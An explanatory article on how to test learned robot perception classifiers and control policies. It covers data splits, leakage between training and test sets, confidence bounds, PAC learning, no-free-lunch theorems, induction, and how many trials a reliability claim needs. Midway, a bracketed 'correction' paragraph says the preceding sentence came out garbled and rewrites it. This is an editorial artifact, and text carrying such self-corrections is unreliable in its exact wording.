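# Testing learned robot rules: when does a test result hold in deployment?

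## What is a learned robot rule, and how is it tested?

A learned robot rule is a mapping from a robot's sensor data to a judgement or an action, which an algorithm fits to examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Most robots mix learned rules with written ones. For example, a warehouse cart might carry goods along aisles where people also walk. A learned rule sorts each picture from the cart's camera into "person" or "no person", and a written rule stops the cart whenever the answer is "person". The stopping rule takes only a line or two of code, but nobody knows how to write a rule for recognising people by hand.

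This is difficult because a picture reaches the computer as a grid of numbers. A worker in a dark jacket, the same worker crouching behind a pallet and the same worker half out of the frame produce grids with very little in common. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of learned components in systems whose failure can hurt people, uses cars as an example, stating that it is unclear how one would even specify that an image contains one.

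Engineers can avoid this where they control the surroundings, as in a fenced factory cell. The National Academies call a fully mapped and modelled environment a "closed world", and one where new obstacles and behaviour keep appearing an "open world". Streets and homes are open worlds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that turn images and verbal instructions into movement, lists what a household robot must handle: furniture that moves, misplaced objects, pets, children, hot surfaces and cleaning chemicals. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, expected that robots in such places would have to learn general rules from experience. Buyers would like a manual that guarantees how the robot behaves under normal conditions. The makers of a learning robot may be unable to write one, because they cannot predict exactly what it will do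 where it works, so test results have to take the place of that guarantee.

### Classifiers and policies

The cart's learned rule is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers usually build classifiers by supervised learning. People attach the correct answer, called a label, to every example, and an algorithm adjusts the rule until its answers match the labels.

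A policy is a learned rule that chooses a robot's actions step by step. Some policies come from reinforcement learning, where the robot or a simulated copy tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Others come from behaviour cloning, where a person steers the robot through the task many times, often by remote control, and an algorithm fits the policy to the recordings.

An evaluator can test a classifier by running it on thousands of stored pictures and counting the mistakes. This doesn't work for a policy, because its actions change what the robot sees next. If a gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, it pushes the cup, and the next camera image shows the cup in a place where no recorded demonstration put it. The evaluator therefore has to let the robot attempt the whole task and score the attempt, and each trial takes up a real robot. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning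 Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) reports that robotics researchers commonly judge a policy on fewer than 50 trials. *π0.5* (2025) tested a policy for household robots in three real homes that had supplied no training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket.

### Training, validation and test sets

Whatever the rule, developers normally divide their examples into sets for different purposes. The algorithm uses the training set to fit the rule. It adjusts the rule's internal numbers, millions or billions of them in a modern neural network, to reduce a "loss function" that measures the errors on the training examples. The National Academies point out that even zero training loss guarantees nothing about new images. For example, a rule that merely stored every training picture with its label would score perfectly on those pictures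 but be useless on a new one.

Developers also make choices that the fitting does not settle, such as how long to train and which of several candidates to keep. They also choose a threshold, which is how high the classifier's score for a picture must be before the cart stops. Developers compare these options on a validation set. The best option in that comparison does well partly because of luck on those particular pictures, so its validation score overstates how good it is. To avoid this bias, developers use a separate test set that played no part in the fitting or the choosing.

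In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied detectors that look for missing people in drone imagery, and published a table showing which data informed each component. They fitted the networks on training portions, set the thresholds on validation portions, and did not use their own field footage to build any component. They also disclose that, in an earlier run, they picked one setting using 200 frames from test portions, and they mark those results as exploratory.

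A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Developers who look at the test score, adjust the rule and test again are using the test set for validation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes this as information leaking out through repeated evaluation, and cites evidence that developers may still choose the right model even though its score is unreliable.

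### Data leakage

Leakage is any information that a rule receives in training but would not have in deployment. It usually inflates the estimate of the rule's performance (*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

The crudest form is the same picture on both sides of the division. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) examined product photographs gathered from the web. When its authors divided the files at random, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical twin in the training set. The classifier got 43.8% of those right and 28.7% of the remainder. (The two groups of pictures may also differ in difficulty, so memory need not account for the whole gap.)

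In robotics, leakage between training and test data usually comes from video. Annotated frames in nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, are half a second apart, so splitting them at random puts nearly identical frames in both sets. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, lists this as a lack of independence. The remedy is to hold out whole recordings for testing. When Venkat and Anjali did this with thermal drone images, the share of people that their detector found fell from 32.7% to 12.3%, with thresholds set to target the same false-alarm rate. They do not claim that leakage explains all of the drop. They had inferred the recordings from frame numbers, without flight logs to check against, and the comparison used a setting they had chosen on test frames.

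Test scenes can share places with the training data as well as pictures, and this can raise scores. NAVSIMv1 is a benchmark that scores the path a driving model plans through recorded street scenes. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. To measure the effect, they trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on a split by geography, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. The three models with cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower after the geographic training, while a model without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. For one of the three, the gap was 6.9 points at spots an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original split even drew stretches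 of road that no camera could see.

Löwens and colleagues had concluded that memory of places was an unlikely explanation for driving scores, because removing one city, Pittsburgh, from the training data caused no drop for one model on a related benchmark. That benchmark uses partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other models on recorded scenes and found losses of about 11 points in Pittsburgh. They leave open whether the effect survives re-rendering. For recorded scenes, their evidence looks strong to me because they compared the same models on the same scenes and included a control that could not have memorised anything.

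[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "For recorded scenes their evidence is strong, since they compared the same models on the same scenes and included a control that could not have memorised a place."]

Leakage does not always change which model comes out best. The four models in that study kept their order under both divisions, although the distances between them changed. Map-drawing models fared worse. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that some lost more than 45 points of accuracy under a geographic division, and that some design choices mattered less than researchers had thought. A decision to deploy depends more on the absolute score than on the order, and leakage distorts that score directly.

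Whether a place shared by the training and test data counts as leakage depends on the robot's job. A cart that will only ever work in the warehouse where its training pictures were taken may legitimately benefit from familiar aisles. A search drone flies over new ground, so Venkat and Anjali hold out both recordings and locations. They accept that tests on shared recordings can legitimately be used to answer a different question.

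### Observed error, true error and representative data

Some definitions make this precise. Write f for the rule, x for an input and y for the correct answer. The deployment distribution D gives the probabilities with which different situations (x, y) appear where the robot works, and the test distribution T gives the probabilities with which they appear in the test. The true error under D is the probability of a wrong answer on a situation drawn from D:

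err_D(f) = P_D[f(x) ≠ y]

Replacing D with T gives the true error under T. Nobody can observe either true error. An evaluator observes k wrong answers on n test examples, which gives an observed error of k/n.

On 2,000 test images that contain a person, the cart's classifier misses 31, an observed miss rate of 1.55%. The miss rate in deployment can differ from this because the test images were selected by chance and because T may differ from D. Testing on more images from the same source reduces the effect of chance but not any mismatch between T and D.

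Test data are representative when evaluators draw them so that the test results estimate, with known error, the results under the deployment distribution. Representativeness depends on the particular use, so the same pictures can be representative for one warehouse and not for another. Marino and Tamburrini call representativeness a fallible background hypothesis that good test scores cannot establish. The hypothesis is often doubtful because, as the National Academies observe, many projects reuse data collected for another purpose.

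Making a test larger doesn't correct for a sample that differs from what the robot meets in deployment. Suppose a hospital's cleaning robot meets half of its people by day and half by night, and its classifier misses 1% of them by day and 5% by night, so its true miss rate at work is 3%. A test on 20,000 daytime pictures will give a figure very near 1%, and another 20,000 daytime pictures will only bring it nearer. A test on 400 pictures drawn at random from all the robot's encounters with people is less precise, but its results centre on the true rate. It will contain about 12 misses, and the observed rate will usually be within two percentage points of 3%.

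The original NAVSIMv1 test set holds 12,146 scenes but gives little information about performance in new places. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose learned policy beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after a small change to the track. More laps on the old track would not have revealed this weakness. The three homes in the *π0.5* trials were new to the robot, which rules out memory of those rooms, but they were not chosen at random, so the results cannot give a success rate for homes in general with a known margin of error.

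### Misses and false stops

The cart's classifier can be wrong in two ways, with different consequences.

| | Classifier outputs "person" | Classifier outputs "no person" |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | Cart stops, correctly | Miss: cart drives on |
| Nobody ahead | False stop | Cart drives on, correctly |

All 2,000 pictures in the test contain a person, so the 1.55% miss rate does not measure false stops. A classifier that labeled every picture "person" would have a miss rate of zero, but it would keep the cart from ever moving.

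Combining misses and false stops into one error rate hides the misses, which are the dangerous errors. Suppose the test also includes 98,000 pictures of empty aisles, and the classifier raises a false stop on 1% of them, or 980. With the 31 misses, that makes 1,011 errors in 100,000 pictures, or 1.01%. Doubling the misses to 62 would raise the combined rate only to 1.04%. A classifier that never output "person" would be 98% accurate on this collection.

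Lowering the threshold makes the cart miss fewer people but stop more often for nothing, so a miss rate means little without the false-stop rate at the same threshold. For example, Venkat and Anjali report both kinds of figure for a standard detector on mountain-search images. One training run found 45.1% of the people at new locations, with 0.87 false alarms per image. An earlier run under the same recipe found 52.6%, but it raised 1.70 false alarms per image.

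### Why proof rarely replaces testing

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. If engineers could prove that the cart always stops for people, they would not need to test it on a sample of cases. Vincent and colleagues explain that such proofs typically require a model of the environment and strictly limit the policy's structure and complexity. For the cart, the model would have to describe how people, clothing, shelving and light turn into pixels, and developers turned to learning because they had no such description.

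Researchers can prove something narrower for some networks, which is that no change to an image below a fixed size will alter the answer. Such a proof doesn't show that the original answer was right, and it doesn't cover a change in the weather, which is not a small change to each pixel. The National Academies add that researchers benchmark the leading methods on small image collections, and they judge verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. Proof may still work for the cart's conventional parts, such as the code that turns "person" into a brake command. To find out whether the classifier recognises people, engineers have to try it on pictures of people.

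## Why should a test result hold for cases nobody has tested?

The cart's classifier missed 31 of the 2,000 people in its test pictures, or 1.55%. A buyer wants to know how often it will miss people who step in front of the cart next year, and nobody has tested it on them. A claim about next year requires two inferences from the test result. Evaluators first infer the miss rate for the source of the sample, which might be every encounter with a person that the cart's camera recorded last year. They then use that rate to infer the miss rate for the encounters the cart will have in deployment.

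Take T (here the distribution of the source) and D as before, but restrict both to situations with a person ahead, so that err_T(f) and err_D(f) are miss rates. The gap between the miss rate at work and the observed rate k/n is then a sum:

err_D(f) − k/n = [err_D(f) − err_T(f)] + [err_T(f) − k/n]

The right bracket is sampling error. The left bracket is the mismatch between deployment and the source, and it doesn't contain n, the number of test pictures.

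### From the sample to its source

To put a limit on the sampling error, statisticians usually assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that the outcome of one draw gives no information about any other, and that every example comes from the same distribution, here T. Evaluators can meet both conditions by drawing pictures from the archive at random.

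The two halves of the assumption have different effects. Suppose each picture scores 1 if the classifier misses the person and 0 otherwise. Because every picture comes from T, each score has expected value err_T(f), and so does the average score k/n, even if the draws depend on one another. Independence keeps the average close to err_T(f), because one hard picture doesn't make the next more likely to be hard, so hard and easy pictures tend to cancel out.

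Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance of a large sampling error:

P(|k/n − err_T(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the margin of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.030 for n = 2,000. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate is within about 3 percentage points of 1.55%, or between 0 and 4.6%. Because the inequality allows for any true rate, exact methods give a narrower interval when misses are rare. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if evaluators repeatedly drew fresh samples of 2,000, at least 95% of the intervals would contain err_T(f). The interval applies only to T, not to another warehouse.

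If the pictures are not independent, the margin can be far wider. Suppose the 2,000 pictures were 100 frames from each of 20 video clips, with one person per clip. In the extreme case, the classifier detects the person in every frame of a clip or in none. The test then gives only 20 independent results, and the margin grows from 3 points to 30. The frames within a policy's trial also depend on one another, so evaluators count each trial as one result and draw each trial's starting conditions independently.

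### Reusing a test set

Hoeffding's inequality also requires developers to fix the rule before they see its test results. Suppose they train 100 versions of the classifier and keep whichever scores best on the 2,000 test pictures. Each version's score has up to a 5% chance of being more than 3 points off. To get a margin that holds for all 100 versions at once, developers can add up the chances of failure and keep the total within 5%. This replaces ln 40 with ln 4,000 in the formula and raises the margin to 4.6 points.

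The margin must be even wider when the developers use each score to decide what to try next. If they make 100 successive changes, and keep or drop each one according to whether the test score improved, they could end with any of 2^100 versions. Covering all of them requires a margin of 13.5 points. This is a worst case, and test scores are usually inflated by less in practice, but the developers can no longer claim the 3-point margin for their final score.

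The choice between versions is affected less than the score, and it has its own bound. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) consider developers who train m candidates on half of their n examples and keep the one with the fewest errors on the other half. On average, the chosen candidate's error exceeds the best candidate's by at most √(ln m / n). With 4,000 examples and 100 candidates, that is 3.4 percentage points. Because the bound depends on m only through its logarithm, it stays useful even when the candidates far outnumber the examples.

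### The hypothesis that the data are representative

Can a robot's makers certify its behaviour on evidence of this kind? Marino and Tamburrini argued in 2006 that they may not be able to. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers judge a learned rule by its performance on examples kept out of training.
2. If the rule does at least as well on these as on the training examples, developers take this as evidence that it will do well on all unobserved examples.
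3. The rule may still do badly on unobserved examples, because it may have overfitted both the training and the test data.
4. The test result therefore supports the rule only on the background hypothesis that the data are sufficiently representative.
5. This hypothesis is fallible, and justifying it appears to be as hard as justifying the inductive inferences of ordinary people and scientists.

Step 5 leads to the problem of induction, which philosophers trace to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Nobody can deduce that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, because we can suppose that they won't without contradiction. Inferring unobserved cases from observed ones has worked before, but that is a reason to trust it now only if the future will resemble the past.

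Step 3 needs correcting. A rule overfits when it matches accidental features of particular examples at the expense of performance on the rest. As evidence that this happens often, Marino and Tamburrini cite a study of ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees, in which overfitting cut accuracy by 10 to 25% on most of the tasks. The rules in that study overfit their training data, which a fresh test set would reveal. A rule cannot overfit a fresh test set used once, because nobody used those examples to build or choose it. Its score may still be high by chance, but Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the score is far from the rule's true accuracy. A rule can overfit a test set that is reused to build or choose it.

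However, the argument works without step 3. Even if a classifier's good score on last year's pictures is valid, it can still do badly on next year's if they are different. Steps 4 and 5 then follow as before.

*Learning robots interacting with humans* (Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, 2008) extended the argument to various background hypotheses, all of them conjectural. A learning algorithm needs an inductive bias, a restriction or preference among the rules it might adopt, and that bias has to suit the task. Reinforcement learning succeeds only if certain assumptions about the robot's environment are correct. For example, a robot that learned to push boxes across a dry floor relies on the floor's friction staying roughly the same. The 2006 paper's discussion of learning theory also mentions the hypotheses that the available rules include a close approximation to the right one and that the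 training labels contain no mistakes.

A fresh test set checks some of these hypotheses much better than others. If no available rule recognises people well, the developers will learn this from the poor test score, so they don't have to justify that hypothesis in advance. Mistaken labels are harder to notice. If the same annotators label the training and test sets and always overlook people behind stacked pallets, the classifier can learn to overlook them too without lowering its test score. The friction assumption holds in every trial on the dry floor, but those trials don't show whether it holds in other conditions. Last year's pictures likewise give no direct evidence about a kind of encounter that begins next year.

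### What PAC learning guarantees

Marino and Tamburrini also asked whether mathematical learning theory could supply the missing certificate. They examined "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of rules is PAC-learnable if some algorithm can, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule whose error is at most ε, whatever the target rule in the class and the distribution of examples. The number of examples and computing steps it needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

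A small case shows where such guarantees come from. Suppose the cart had 20 yes/no features to go on, such as "warm" and "upright", and the correct rule required some features to be present, required others to be absent and ignored the rest. There are 3^20 such rules, about 3.5 billion. A rule with a true error above ε gets n independent examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). Adding this up over all the rules in the class H gives a chance of at most |H|e^(−εn) that any bad rule survives. To push that chance down to δ, the developers need

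n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

If an algorithm finds a rule that makes no mistakes on about 2,500 training examples, we can be 95% confident that the rule will be wrong on at most 1% of new cases, even before anyone has tested it.

For a neural network with a million 32-bit weights, the same formula requires more than two billion examples. Theorists have sharper bounds, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald report a continuing debate over the lack of a good explanation of why deep networks succeed. A test set avoids this difficulty because, once the developers have fixed one rule, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it however many other rules the algorithm could have chosen.

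Marino and Tamburrini doubt that PAC learning can certify robots, for reasons that vary in strength. They cite a 1988 result by Leonard Pitt and Valiant that simple-looking rules of the form "(a and b) or (c and d)", with any number of features in each bracket, are not PAC-learnable. The result assumes a standard conjecture about computing time and applies only to learners that must output a rule in that same form. A learner without that restriction can output the equivalent rule "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)", and efficient algorithms exist for learning rules of this second kind. A robot's makers have no reason to care about the logical form, so this example should not worry them much. However, other classes of rules do appear to be hard to learn efficiently in any form, under the assumptions that cryptographers rely on.

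The original framework requires a good rule in the class and error-free labels, but later theory drops both requirements. Sterkenburg and Grünwald analyse empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training examples. On average, the chosen rule's true error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln|H| / 2n), whatever the distribution and however noisy the labels. For the 3.5 billion rules (|H|) and 2,500 examples (n), that is 6.6 percentage points. This guarantee is weaker, because the best rule in the class may itself be poor.

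The PAC guarantee covers errors on the distribution that supplied the training examples. If developers draw pictures at random from the day shift, the guarantee holds for the day shift. Anyone who relies on it at night has to assume that the day's pictures represent the night's, just as a developer with a test set does. Marino and Tamburrini therefore also draw a misleading contrast between PAC learning, where randomly chosen examples suffice, and the practical methods that need representative ones.

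Their strongest point is that a guarantee of few errors doesn't rule out disastrous ones. The same is true of test results, because each miss counts once in the 1.55%, whether the cart was moving slowly past a worker or heading at full speed for someone on the floor.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

A more radical doubt comes from a group of results that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with objects that have three yes/no features, which makes eight possible objects. An algorithm sees the correct labels of six and has to label the other two. There are four possible combinations of correct labels for those two. Whatever the algorithm answers, it gets both labels right under one combination, one right under two, and neither right under the last. If all four combinations are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error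 of one half on those two objects.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He applied this to cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly hold out part of their data and keep the candidate that does best on the held-out parts. In his view, choosing the best candidate this way has no more formal justification than choosing the worst. If that is right, a good test score is no reason to deploy one classifier instead of another.

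Critics replied that Wolpert's averaging assumes its conclusion, because if every labelling is equally likely, seen cases carry no information about unseen ones and nobody could learn anything. Wolpert answered that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real distribution over worlds favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden is Wolpert's, because he has given no good reason to think that worlds have objective probabilities at all, let alone equal ones.

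Wolpert's average gives every possible labelling of the pictures equal weight. With a great many possible pictures, almost all labellings have no pattern, and without a pattern any classifier gets about half of its fresh test pictures wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, its chance of making 31 errors or fewer on 2,000 pictures, some with people and some without, is then below 1 in 10^400. Anyone who had given even a tiny probability to learnable patterns would reject the idea that the labels have no pattern after seeing such a result. Oddly, Wolpert's average stays the same, because equal weights leave practically no probability for learnable patterns.

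A weaker theorem holds even without equal weights. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Developers therefore cannot know from the mathematics alone that their algorithm is suited to recognizing people in warehouses. They can find out with a fresh test set, at least for pictures from the same source.

Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, accept that learning needs an inductive bias and ask what sort of bias makes learning reliable. Their answer uses the VC dimension, a measure that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed. A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points "yes" or "no", some rule in the class fits the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines can separate three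 suitably placed points on a sheet of paper in every way but can never do this for four, so their VC dimension is 3. One can calculate how many examples will bring the chosen rule close to the best in its class, whatever distribution the examples come from, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Harman and Kulkarni take this kind of reliability to be what justifies an inductive method.

In a related reply, Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, data and a model, where the model is the class of rules that the user considers promising. Given any reasonably small class, minimising training errors leads towards its best rule and maximising them leads towards its worst, so Wolpert was wrong to treat the two as equally justified. However, this justification is relative to the model, and no model has a justification that holds in every situation (*Statistical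 learning theory and Occam's razor*, 2023). The guarantee for minimising errors also depends on i.i.d. sampling, an assumption that Sterkenburg and Grünwald say theorists can relax only a little.

### How far random sampling answers the sceptic

Random sampling answers a good part of Hume's doubt. Suppose an archive holds a million encounters with people, and a random number generator picks 2,000 of them for the test. Nobody has tested the other 998,000, but at least 95% of all possible selections of 2,000 have a miss rate within about 3 percentage points of the archive's. This follows from counting alone, whatever the encounters are like, so evaluators don't have to assume that nature is uniform. They do have to trust the labels and trust that the generator favoured no selection over another. These beliefs are also empirical, but they are much narrower than Hume's principle and easier to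 check.

A sceptic can still say that this particular selection may be one of the unlucky 5%. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, raises a related objection to justifying methods by their long-run success. A passenger about to board a plane wants to hear that the theory behind its design is well supported, but a defender of long-run guarantees can only reply that scientists reached the theory by a method that will eventually get to the truth. The objection is weaker against a test of one fixed classifier, because the 3-point margin already holds at 2,000 pictures. It still applies in part, because an evaluator who tests many carts can expect at most one interval in twenty to miss the true rate, but won't know which ones.

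Random sampling doesn't help with next year's encounters, because none of them could have been drawn. To extend the result to them, evaluators must assume that D matches T, or at least that the miss rate is the same under both. Suppose the warehouse issues new overalls that appear nowhere in the archive, and people wear them in a tenth of next year's encounters. Even if the classifier misses people in exactly 1.55% of the other encounters, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 11.4%, and the test cannot narrow that range.

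Elliott Sober argued that Hume confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The first claim doesn't imply the second. The cart's evaluators can rely on a local assumption, that the clothing, lighting and camera will stay much as they were. They can partly check it by asking the warehouse manager what is about to change. The manager's answer rests on past experience, which needs its own assumptions, and so on without end. Samir Okasha finds this regress less troubling than the circularity Hume identified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that this settles the matter, and conclude that a complete justification of what an algorithm has learned runs into the original problem of induction.

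That agrees with Marino and Tamburrini, but it gives no special reason to distrust learned rules, because an engineer who expects last year's brake tests to hold next year faces the same regress. In practice, though, the engineer knows that heat and wear weaken brakes, and so tests them hot and worn. Nobody has a comparable list of conditions to test for the classifier, so a manager who orders new overalls or replaces the lamps cannot predict whether the 1.55% will still apply.

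## How many trials does a reliability claim need?

Suppose the overalls and the lamps stay as they are, and evaluators can draw test conditions at random from exactly those the robot will meet. Then only chance can mislead them, and running more trials makes that less likely. The number of trials they need depends mostly on how low a failure rate they want to claim.

### A run without failures

The easiest case is a perfect record. If a policy fails in a share p of all trials, and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 trials cleanly, so 20 clean trials are weak evidence against a 5% failure rate. At 59 trials the chance drops below 5%. Evaluators who see 59 clean trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because a policy with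 that rate or a higher one would produce such a record less than once in twenty tests. For any other rate p they need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the answer is roughly 3/p, and a tenfold lower rate takes about ten times as many trials.

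Robotics papers seldom report nearly this many trials. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual test of a policy at 20 to 30 hardware trials. A perfect score on 20 trials supports only the claim that the policy fails less than 14% of the time, and a perfect score on 50 lowers that limit to 5.8%.

The zero-failure rule also often rejects good policies. A policy that fails in 0.5% of trials, half the limit in the second row, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 2,800 trials. That failure rate is nearly thirty times lower than the 1% limit its makers can claim after it passes.

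Evaluators can plan to allow one failure, but the claim of a failure rate below 1% then takes 473 trials instead of 299. They can't switch to this plan after seeing a failure at trial 250. If they could, a policy with a 1% failure rate would pass with either no failures in 299 trials or one in 473, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Retraining and retesting until some version passes is worse. If the retrained policy still fails 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten attempts will produce 299 trials without a failure.

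### When some trials fail

Most tests include failures, and evaluators then want a range for the true failure rate. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact method in 1934. For k failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 2.5% probability. The lower end is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. Setting k to zero and putting the whole 5% on the upper end gives the zero-failure rule again.

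For the cart's 31 misses in 2,000 pictures, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.2%, much narrower than the 0 to 4.6% from Hoeffding's inequality. Tests of policies produce wider intervals because they use far fewer trials. In introducing its simulation benchmark RoboLab, NVIDIA gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 63 of 70 trials, or 90%. The interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, about fifteen times as many, and the same observed rate, the interval runs from 88.0% to 91.8%, about a quarter as wide.

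Several popular formulas for confidence intervals on a success rate do not guarantee their nominal confidence level. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) lists the Wald, Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull intervals among them. The 95% Wald interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%.

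The correction for picking the best of several candidates also applies here. With ten candidates, claiming that the winner fails less than 1% of the time requires 528 trials of each candidate with no failures.

### A tighter limit, and a limit for every score

The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than it has to be. Successes come in whole numbers, so its limits move in jumps, and its real confidence is usually above the stated 95%. Vincent and colleagues revived a little-used lower limit on the success rate whose confidence is exactly 95%. They add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, k. The limit is then the success rate at which a total no larger than the observed one would have a probability of exactly 95%. It equals the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for k successes if the random number is zero, and otherwise falls between the limits for k and k + 1.

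At the same confidence level, no other method gives a lower limit with a smaller average shortfall from the true success rate. However, two evaluators with identical records will report slightly different limits. The difference matters most in small tests, where one success more or less moves the limit furthest. Vincent and colleagues also showed how to compute the worst-case average shortfall, so evaluators can choose the shortfall and confidence they want and calculate how many trials they need before testing.

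They tried this on a robot arm whose policy pours ice from a red cup into a sink. The table held no other objects during training. With a second red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 trials. With other objects on the table, none of them red, it succeeded in 38 of 50. At 95% confidence, the lower limits on the success rate are 3.5% and 64.1%. (The Clopper-Pearson limit for 4 successes is 2.8%.) A customer who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy for tables where the other objects aren't red, but these results don't support accepting it where there is a second red object. With 50 trials, the lower limit can fall below the true rate by as much as 11.8 percentage points on average, so a policy with a true rate close to 60% would usually not be accepted.

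A success rate does not measure how badly the failures went. If each trial receives a score, such as the share of the ice that lands in the sink, evaluators can plot the share of trials at or below each score. Vincent and colleagues raise the whole curve by a fixed amount, chosen so that, with 95% confidence, the true curve is at or below the raised one everywhere. For 50 trials, that amount is about 17 percentage points. If 10% of the trials put less than half the ice in the sink, the true share is at most about 27%, and the same margin applies to all other scores simultaneously. This can reveal when a policy has a good average but a long tail of very poor results, although a 17-point margin is far too wide for assessing events that happen once in a thousand trials.

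To check both limits, they changed colours in five simulated tasks. For each task, they computed 100 limits of each kind, using 40 trials for each limit, and compared them with the results of 1,000 trials. The limits held in 90 to 97 cases out of 100, depending on the task, compared with the 95 expected in theory. The uncorrected observed curves were too optimistic about half the time.

### Stopping early

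These guarantees require independent trials from one fixed distribution. Vincent and colleagues note that evaluators break this requirement if they run trials until enough favourable results have come in, or if they test while the surroundings change, for example as the sun sets. They advise evaluators to write down before testing how many trials they will run and how they will choose the starting conditions.

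Evaluators are strongly tempted to stop when the results look good, because someone has to reset the scene by hand after each trial. If an evaluator compares two equally good policies, applies an ordinary 5% significance test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist is about 19%.

Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP, which compares the success rates of two policies. The evaluators first set an acceptable risk of a false verdict, such as 5%, and a maximum number of trials. STEP spreads the risk evenly over those trials. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the evaluators declare a winner only if equally good policies would produce such a lopsided score rarely enough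 to keep the total risk within the set limit. Otherwise they run another pair.

On a towel-folding task, where two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, STEP would have needed 19 to 23 trials of each to reach a decision, depending on the maximum number set beforehand. In another experiment, a policy for cleaning up a spill dropped from 80% to 28% success when the towel and mug looked unfamiliar, and STEP needed only 8 to 13 trials per condition to confirm the drop. Smaller differences take more trials to confirm. Two publicly available policies, Octo and OpenVLA, put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and STEP was inconclusive. Snyder and colleagues estimate that if those were the true rates, the evaluators would need a budget of 500 trials per policy. Robotics papers typically run 10 to 60, so many reported improvements of this size could easily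 be due to chance.

Scoring partial progress saves trials, because a policy that gets 90% of the way through a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of zero. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built a sequential test for such scores that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the new policy is better. After each pair of trials, the evaluators multiply the gambler's money by

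1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' scores, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the share of the gambler's money that is bet, chosen using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore stop as soon as it does and declare the new policy better at 95% confidence. With ξ fixed at one half, this would take eight pairs in a row in which the new policy succeeds completely and the old one fails completely. On real and simulated results, the test needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure.

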